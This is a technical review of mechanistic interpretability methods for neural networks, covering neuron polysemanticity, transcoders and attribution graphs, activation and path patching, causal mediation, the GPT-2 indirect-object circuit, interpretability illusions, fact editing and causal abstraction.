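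A change in output can also be misleading about what a neuron normally does. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed the activation of each of a language model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. So many neurons are unlikely to play a part in how the model normally identifies itself. A strong push can put a network into a state that no ordinary text produces, much as strong stimulation can put a brain into a state that does not normally occur.

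### Single neurons or learned features

An explanation shorter than the full list of weights has to describe the network in terms of parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many seem to respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

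The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains how two neurons could represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 might mean "dog", while 1 and 0.5 might mean "apple". The drawback is that when several concepts occur together, their combined activations can look like those of another concept.

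Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose one neuron's activation is the amount of "dog" plus the amount of "car", and another's is "dog" minus "car". Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are only two concepts for two neurons, and adding or subtracting the activations recovers them exactly. The neurons look polysemantic only because the researcher chose to treat each one as a separate part, instead of using these combinations.

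In either case, researchers looked for better parts by training a second model on the activations. The most common kind is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of features, each a pattern across many neurons, and represents every set of activations as a combination of a few of those features.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that much of this work rested on misread evidence. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped to establish the older view. He now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. The article adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron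 still detects cats and cars.

Cammarata attributes much of the mess in InceptionV1 to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. He then trained versions with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. This is good evidence that superposition isn't inevitable in a network of that size, but weaker evidence about networks that nobody has redesigned.

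His figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in this model can have a positive or a negative activation, and he counts the two signs as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He treats these figures as a rough indication, because they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

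In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing this figure directly with the 90%, since the two come from different models and methods. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison for GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is about 4 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the increase. Better tools and a more generous standard could both have contributed.

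Nanda thinks the standard is too generous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. The problem appears in one of Cammarata's own examples, a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The training history explains why these inputs share a neuron, but anyone predicting what the neuron responds to still has to learn at least two rules.

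A better test is whether a short description predicts what a neuron does. Counting the neuron's meanings will not settle the question, because any two inputs have something in common. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Cammarata's colleagues, reports three such tests on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents that run experiments wrote a description of each neuron. A second AI model then used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions also helped produce text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

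The remaining test bears most directly on causation. Tigges and colleagues disabled a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then supplied activations simulated from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the reversible damage. The figure applies only to strong activations, where neurons have most of their influence. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A neuron can respond to a seemingly arbitrary mixture of inputs and still have a consistent effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password cracker called John the Ripper and the question of who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John. In about 1% or fewer of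 the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

Even if individual neurons were readable, there would still be a great many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was also less favourable than Tigges and colleagues' original figures suggested. They had removed 92.2% of the activations in one set of neurons but left untouched another set that is always active. With both sets included,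 the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In his deliberately absurd example in the Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with one that represents socks. Correct descriptions of two neurons do not reveal what they do together. Rare combinations also have little effect on averages over ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, which such averages mostly leave out.

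Neurons therefore appear to be much better parts for a mechanistic explanation than most researchers believed a few years ago. This removes one reason for training a second model to find features, but researchers still need to explain how hundreds of thousands of active neurons combine to produce an answer.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A replacement model is a more readable model that researchers fit to imitate a network's inner computation. Its usual building block is the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder describes one set of activations, whereas a transcoder imitates a step in the computation, by taking the input of an MLP block and trying to reproduce its output. Its features a and its output T are

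a = f(E·x + b)

T(x) = D·a + d

where x is the block's input. The matrix E determines what activates each feature, D determines what each feature contributes, and b and d are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ × penalty

on average over a large body of text. The squared term measures how far the imitation is from the real output. The penalty grows as more features become active, so it favours short descriptions.

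The researcher chooses λ, which affects how many features the replacement model uses for the same network. Suppose the true output is a single number, 10. One feature can reproduce 7 of it, for a squared error of 9, and adding a second feature would raise that to 9.5, for a squared error of 0.25. If each active feature adds λ to the total being minimized, the second feature lowers the total when λ is 1 but raises it when λ is 10, because it reduces the error by 8.75.

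In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built replacement models for whole networks. Each feature in these models reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With every MLP block replaced, their largest model of an 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

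An imitation that often gives a different answer cannot explain a particular answer reliably, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They produce a diagram called an attribution graph as follows:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Run the transcoder features on the same prompt. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the imitation.
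3. Hold the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The effect of each active feature on the input to a later one is then linear, and equals the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
4. Draw these effects as arrows between features, and remove those that contribute little to the output.

The team prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer, Austin. The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The team reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

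The error terms make the corrected model reproduce the network's output exactly on that prompt, whatever features it uses, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. If the true MLP output is 10 and the features supply 7, the error term is 3, and if they supply 1, the error term is 9. A large error term means much of the computation passes through an uninterpreted part of the graph. The term is valid only for the recorded run. If a researcher changes an earlier feature, the correct error may no longer be 3, but the graph keeps it at 3.

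A common score for replacement models can understate their errors. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Interpretability papers often reported the share of loss recovered, which made the autoencoders look better. For example, a model's loss might be 2.0 normally, 10.0 when researchers delete the activations, and 2.4 when they substitute the autoencoder's version. The autoencoder has then recovered 95% of the loss, although an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 is large for a language model. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed in a reply that such percentages are misleadingly high. The 2.9% rise in loss when Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations may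 also matter more than it appears to, since a small change in loss can represent a lot of training.

### When an imitation uses a different mechanism

A replacement model can match a network's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data. A replacement that computes 2·x₁ gives the same outputs on that data, so the two models are observationally equivalent. Intervening to set x₂ to zero distinguishes them, because it halves the network's output and leaves the replacement's unchanged.

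Researchers at Anthropic found a related error in a small network that computed absolute values. When one input occurred very often in the training data, the transcoder used a feature to detect that input and supply its answer, although the network had no such part. This feature improved the transcoder's score because it covered a common case with few active features.

Researchers have also fitted sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, before any training. The usual summary scores were often not enough to show whether an autoencoder had captured computation that a network learned in training.

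The best evidence comes from making the same change in the replacement model and the original network. The circuit-tracing researchers altered features in both and compared the effects, which agreed reasonably well one layer later but less well over further layers. This supports using the graphs as a source of hypotheses about short steps in a computation, while long chains of arrows need to be tested separately.

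Later methods try to make the replacement model match the network more closely. The first version of Anthropic's attribution graphs held attention patterns constant, but in 2025 Anthropic extended the graphs to trace which pairs of features produce those patterns. Goodfire published work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, so that a researcher can ask which components are needed to produce a given output. inneratom-ai credits the research lab Transluce with showing, in November 2025, that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be both sparse and faithful. These circuits don't require a transcoder, although choosing which neurons to include still involves approximation.

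### Comparison with models fitted to brain data

Replacement models and dynamic causal models both provide simpler equations for a complicated system, but researchers fit them for different reasons and can test them in different ways.

| | Dynamic causal model of a brain | Replacement model of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for fitting a model | Nobody has the true equations | The true equations are too long to understand |
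| Data | Noisy recordings of a few signals | Exact activations throughout the network |
| Limit on complexity | Priors, through the model evidence | A penalty whose size the researcher chooses |
| What the leftover error contains | Noise, and anything the model omits | Computation that the features do not capture |
| Possible tests | Stimulation, where it is safe and practical | Any change to any activation, on any input |

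A hidden brain region can mislead someone who fits a dynamic causal model, because the recordings may show only its effects. A trained network has no parts hidden in this way, so if two features in a replacement model share a cause that the model omits, a researcher can find that cause in the original activations. The leftover error is also more useful, because it is the same each time the same prompt is run. The researcher can examine it for whatever the features missed.

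The ambiguity between coupling and gain does carry over to transcoders. If a transcoder uses the rectifier, doubling a feature's input weights and constant while halving its output weights leaves the imitation unchanged. The size of a feature's activation therefore has no meaning on its own, just as a recording could not determine the coupling c separately from the instrument gain g. Attribution graphs avoid the problem because the strength of each arrow is the activation times the outgoing weight, and this product stays the same under such rescaling. The training penalty needs a similar correction, because training could reduce a penalty on activations alone by shrinking every activation and enlarging the output weights to match, without making the description any simpler.

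## Intervening inside a trained network

In a trained network, researchers can change exactly the activations they choose, which they cannot do by stimulating a brain. The result still needs interpreting, because it depends on the new value and on how the rest of the network responds.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a part's contribution. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three common ways to do this: setting the activation to zero, setting it to its average over many inputs, or replacing it with its value on another input. The third is the operation behind activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris":

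1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activation of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved activation.
3. Let the model compute the rest, and see whether it now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

A change inserted into one part of a network can spread along every route out of that part. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which follows a single route from a sender to a receiver. The sender is usually an attention head, one of several units that make up an attention block, and the receiver is a later head or the final output.

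1. Run the model on the original text and on a comparison text, and record the activations.
2. Run the original text again, giving the sender its activation from the comparison text. Hold every other head at its original value, so that the change cannot travel through them.
3. Record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original text once more, insert that input at the receiver and let everything after it change as it normally would.

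Patching every part of a large model takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in that activation. The estimate can be badly wrong if the output is not linear in the activation. Suppose the output is max(0, h − 2), where h is the activation, and patching would raise h from 1 to 5. The gradient at 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but the output rises from 0 to 3.

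### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took its definitions of these effects from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. In a network, a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

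Let y(u, z) be the output when the input is u and the part has activation z, and let z(u) be the activation that the part normally has on input u. When the input changes from u to u′, the effects are

total = y(u′, z(u′)) − y(u, z(u))

direct = y(u′, z(u)) − y(u, z(u))

indirect = y(u, z(u′)) − y(u, z(u))

The direct effect is how much the output changes when we change the input but hold the part at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, we keep the old input and give the part the value it would have under the new input. This procedure is called activation patching.

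Vig and colleagues divided each effect by the original output, because the outputs varied widely between sentences. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early family of language models, and defined the output as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". After "The nurse said that", the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

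In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, intervening on ten of the 144 heads had as large an indirect effect as intervening on all of them. The heads acted mostly independently. Vig and colleagues found that the summed effects of changing each head alone differed from the effect of changing them all together by at most 11.3%. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

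### Two copies of the same signal

The effects need not add up in this way. In one example network, the input is 0 or 1, two units copy it, and the output is max(h₁, h₂), the larger of their two activations. The table compares this network with one that outputs min(h₁, h₂), the smaller activation.

| Output rule | Input 1, one unit set to 0 | Input 1, both set to 0 | Input 0, one unit patched to 1 |
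|---|---|---|---|
| max(h₁, h₂) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(h₁, h₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, ablating either unit on input 1 leaves the output at 1, so neither unit is necessary for it. On input 0, patching in either unit's value from the run on input 1 is sufficient to produce a 1. In the second network, each unit is necessary and neither is sufficient. Testing only for necessity would therefore miss both units of the first network, and testing only for sufficiency would miss both units of the second.

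The mediation effects also differ. Changing the input from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1 in both networks, but with h₁ as the mediator, the direct and indirect effects are both 1 in the first network and both 0 in the second.

All these results also depend on the comparison run. Patching h₁ from another run on the same input would change nothing in either network.

Cirillo and colleagues report a similar pattern in a network that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of rain and patched in activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching any one of the first three MLP blocks changed the answer to "vacuum cleaner". They conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the answer. The experiment shows that each block's activation is sufficient to produce that answer when the network is otherwise processing rain, but not that the network needs any particular one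 of them to recognise a vacuum cleaner.

*Lost in translation*, an article on causation in the brain, argues that the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" work for simple causal chains but not for systems in which many factors act together. In such systems, a single factor is typically a necessary part of some set of factors that is sufficient for the result, but other sets could also produce it.

### The indirect-object circuit

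Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the odds of "Mary" over "John". It averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy on the same task, presumably because it required the right name to beat every other word, not just the wrong name.

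To ablate a head, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This removed information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. They began at the output and used path patching to work backwards, asking at each stage which earlier heads influenced the ones they had just found. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

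- Previous-token heads record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it.
- Induction heads use that record at the second "John" to find where the name first appeared.
- Duplicate-token heads find the earlier "John" without that record.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the next heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.
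- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name that the name movers raise.
- Backup name mover heads copy the name when the ordinary name movers are missing.

When Wang and colleagues fed a name to each of the three name movers, that name was among the top five words in the head's output more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. Reversing the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing the name signal lowered it to 1.77. Reversing both changed it to −3.16, which favors "John" almost as strongly as the original difference favored "Mary".

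They then scored the whole circuit on three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. Faithfulness compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. With all the other heads ablated but the MLP blocks still working normally, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Minimality requires each head to matter in at least one setting, and every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

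The third test, completeness, measures whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made them differ by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so a high faithfulness score could not have revealed that those heads were missing.

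*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task. This definition is ambiguous when a network has redundant parts. In the max network, either unit alone is a minimal circuit that reproduces every output, but neither is a complete account of how the network works.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

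### Activations outside the normal range

Even a simple ablation can put a network in a state that no real input produces. Suppose a unit's activation h is between 4 and 6 on every real input, and a later unit computes max(0, 3 − h). The later unit's activation is 0 on all of those inputs, but setting h to 0 raises it to 3. Any change this causes in the network's output is a real effect of the ablation, but it is not evidence of what h normally does.

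Using the average is safer in this example, but a unit that is always either 1 or −1 never takes its average value of zero. Even a value from a real run may never occur together with the other activations. In the max network, ablating one unit on input 1 leaves the pair at 0 and 1, a combination that never occurs naturally.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods often push activations away from their natural distribution. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The paper calls these departures pernicious if they distort what an intervention shows about the network's normal computation, and harmless otherwise. It also proposes a training method that keeps interventions closer to natural activations. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this method reduces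 the departures overall but does not target the pernicious ones.

As a practical check, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that lie far from their normal average, taking into account how the activations vary together. It classifies a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two outputs. A large effect warrants a closer look, but it does not show which pathway produced it, and a genuine cause can also have a large effect.

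To test such detectors, researchers need cases where they know the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* creates these cases by adding pathways to a real model without changing its normal computation on the test prompts. An intervention that works by activating an added pathway is therefore pernicious by construction. Researchers can use these cases to compare detectors, although pathways that arise in training may be harder to spot than added ones.

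### Parts that compensate for one another

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name mover heads at once, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated. Compensation can therefore hide a part's importance in a network, as it can in a brain.

One response is path patching, which holds the other heads at their original values so that they cannot compensate. The result measures the sender's own contribution through the chosen route. Ordinary ablation measures a different causal effect, namely what the model can do without the part, including any compensation.

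In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the backups. They measure the effect of removing each head, first with the name movers present and then without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In their version of the task, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight known backups as well reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

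The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead of the name movers did similar damage, but the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance. The method therefore detects backups for the name movers, not just heads that matter more whenever the model is damaged. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit reduced the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half of the gap.

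The word "backup" suggests that a head waits until another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no switch is involved. They studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. They varied the signal in these core neurons gradually and measured the contribution E of other parts to the correct answer:

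E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the core neurons do not distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. It always opposes the core signal, so weakening that signal also weakens the opposition. Of 81 parts that the core neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the signal and 13 showed no reliable response. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted those at intermediate values fairly well.

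The two accounts are compatible. A head with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the normal model and 2 when the core signal is absent. Gong and colleagues' method would identify it as a dormant backup, although its response to the core signal never changed. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit fitted the straight line and were counterweights, while the other three may work differently.

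*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct each other on nearly all tokens in ordinary runs, which supports the idea of a standing opposition. But the opposition is not always a direct response to the missing part. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examined heads in the model Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. Removing these heads completely made the backup heads contribute more, but removing only their direct input to the backups did not, so the response must depend on other routes as well.

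### Patches that work through dormant pathways

Patching a whole head or layer can be too coarse, since each may carry several kinds of information. Researchers therefore also patch a direction, which is a fixed combination of activations, and often use a program to search for the direction with the largest effect. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can succeed for the wrong reason.

Their smallest example has three units with activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and an output of

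y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ alone would also give 5, but here the difference in h₁ has activated a dormant pathway through h₂.

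Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. Patching the best direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average. But patching the entire layer did not reduce it, and when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. Patching it reduced the difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, and by 127.5% without the disconnected part.

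In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test would also reject good explanations. In the three-unit network, h₃ is the unit that carries the signal, yet they calculate that removing the disconnected part of its direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. However, patching along a direction requires restoring the shortened direction to its full length, and their calculation omits this step. When the step is included, the output is 5 for both the h₃ direction and the misleading one. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports their broader complaint for a different reason.

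They also point out that patching the direction in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several parts may contribute to the same signal. The stronger evidence for their interpretation is that patching the whole layer had no such effect. If the layer normally carried the signal, replacing everything in it should have changed the answer at least as much as replacing one direction, unless two signals in the layer cancel out, which they consider possible but unlikely.

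Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, draw from the dispute the general lesson that a good test score does not establish a mechanism unless the researcher can also defend the assumptions behind the test, such as that patching did not open a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions, though several discussed some of them.

### Where researchers find a fact and where they can change it

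*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where patching locates it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Causal tracing located each fact by adding noise to the subject of a sentence and then restoring the original activations in a few layers at a time. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The method locates the fact in the layers where restoring the activations brings that probability back up.

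They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. At ROME's default layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods, whose success varied more. Even when they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

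Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer had no part in producing the original answer, because layers add their contributions together. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when the total is positive and "Rome" when it is negative. One layer contributes 2 and a later one contributes nothing. Changing the later layer's contribution to −4 makes the total −2, so the model answers "Rome". Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored facts in roughly this way, and conclude that tracing and editing are ways of answering different questions. Makelov and colleagues add that an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

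Later work shows that locating a fact can still be useful. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) chose individual neurons to edit and got better results than earlier methods that relied on causal tracing. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied a model with a separate memory in which each fact had a single controlling location. Intervening on other locations left recall intact, and the model also read the controlling location when a two-step question required the fact. The place where a fact is found can therefore also be the place to edit it, if the architecture gives each fact one location. Most of this research concerns simple facts, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that other kinds of learning may follow a different pattern.

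### Perturbing many parts at once

Testing one part at a time cannot reveal the redundancy in the max network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) examined how much such tests miss in a 19-neuron network that plays Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human player.

Removing neuron 0 hardly affected the score, but cutting its connection to itself lowered the score more than cutting any other connection. Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that inhibition, the player freezes and gets shot. Also cutting the connection from the input neuron restores the score, because nothing then excites neuron 0. Neuroscientists have described similar cases in animals and people, where a second lesion undoes the harm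 from the first.

To take combinations into account, they calculated each part's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. If v(S) is the score when only the parts in set S are working, the Shapley value of part i is the average of

v(S with i) − v(S)

over all the orders in which one could add the parts back. The values add up to the score of the intact network. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, and the input that excites it had a negative value.

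Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. Whether they do depends on the question, since removing neuron 0 correctly shows whether the network can do without it. The Shapley value averages over many heavily damaged networks, which may behave in ways the intact one never does. It also takes a lot of computation. Even for 19 neurons, Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated it from 1,000 random orders, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Later, in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used multi-part perturbation to show that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution.

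A Shapley value does not show how parts work together. On input 1, each unit has a value of 0.5 both in the max network, where either unit can replace the other, and in the min network, where both are needed. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also measured interactions, by taking the joint contribution of two parts and subtracting what each contributes when the other is missing. In the max network this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. In the min network it gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which shows that the units depend on each other.

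## Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Intervening on single parts of a network shows which ones affect its output. But an explanation such as "this network adds its first two inputs and then adds the third" describes the steps of a procedure rather than individual units or attention heads. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an explanation is true of a network. It treats the procedure as a small causal model and requires interventions on that model to have the same results as corresponding interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.

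### Translating between the two models

To compare a network with a simple model, a researcher has to say where in the network each of the model's variables is. This takes two choices. The researcher assigns each variable its own group of activations, and chooses a function τ that turns the activations in a group into a value of the variable. Some activations may belong to no variable. The simple model is then a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i on these groups,

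τ(network on x under i) = simple model on τ(x) under τ(i)

For a simple causal model to match a network, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. The simple model can leave out most of the network's connections, as long as it predicts the effects of these interventions. The assignment of groups locates the variables, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention does not do this by itself.

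Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b at some location and then adds c. To test it, they use an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations at the location. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 9.
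2. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but insert the saved activations.
3. Compare the output with the simple model's. With S set to 9 and c still 3, the model predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 would not distinguish a location that holds a + b from one that holds a + c or b + c. Each number in the source is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6 to the original total of 6. A source of (7, 0, 0) would tell the three possibilities apart.

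| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 9 |
| b + c | 12 | 1 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output the simple model predicts. If a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are a million pairs of base and source inputs. A location that held a + b would match the predictions for a + b on all of these pairs, while one that held b + c would match on 6.7% of them.

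### Learning where a variable lies

The test requires a location, and looking for variables in separate groups of neurons can miss them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. The network should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units mix the inputs:

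h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

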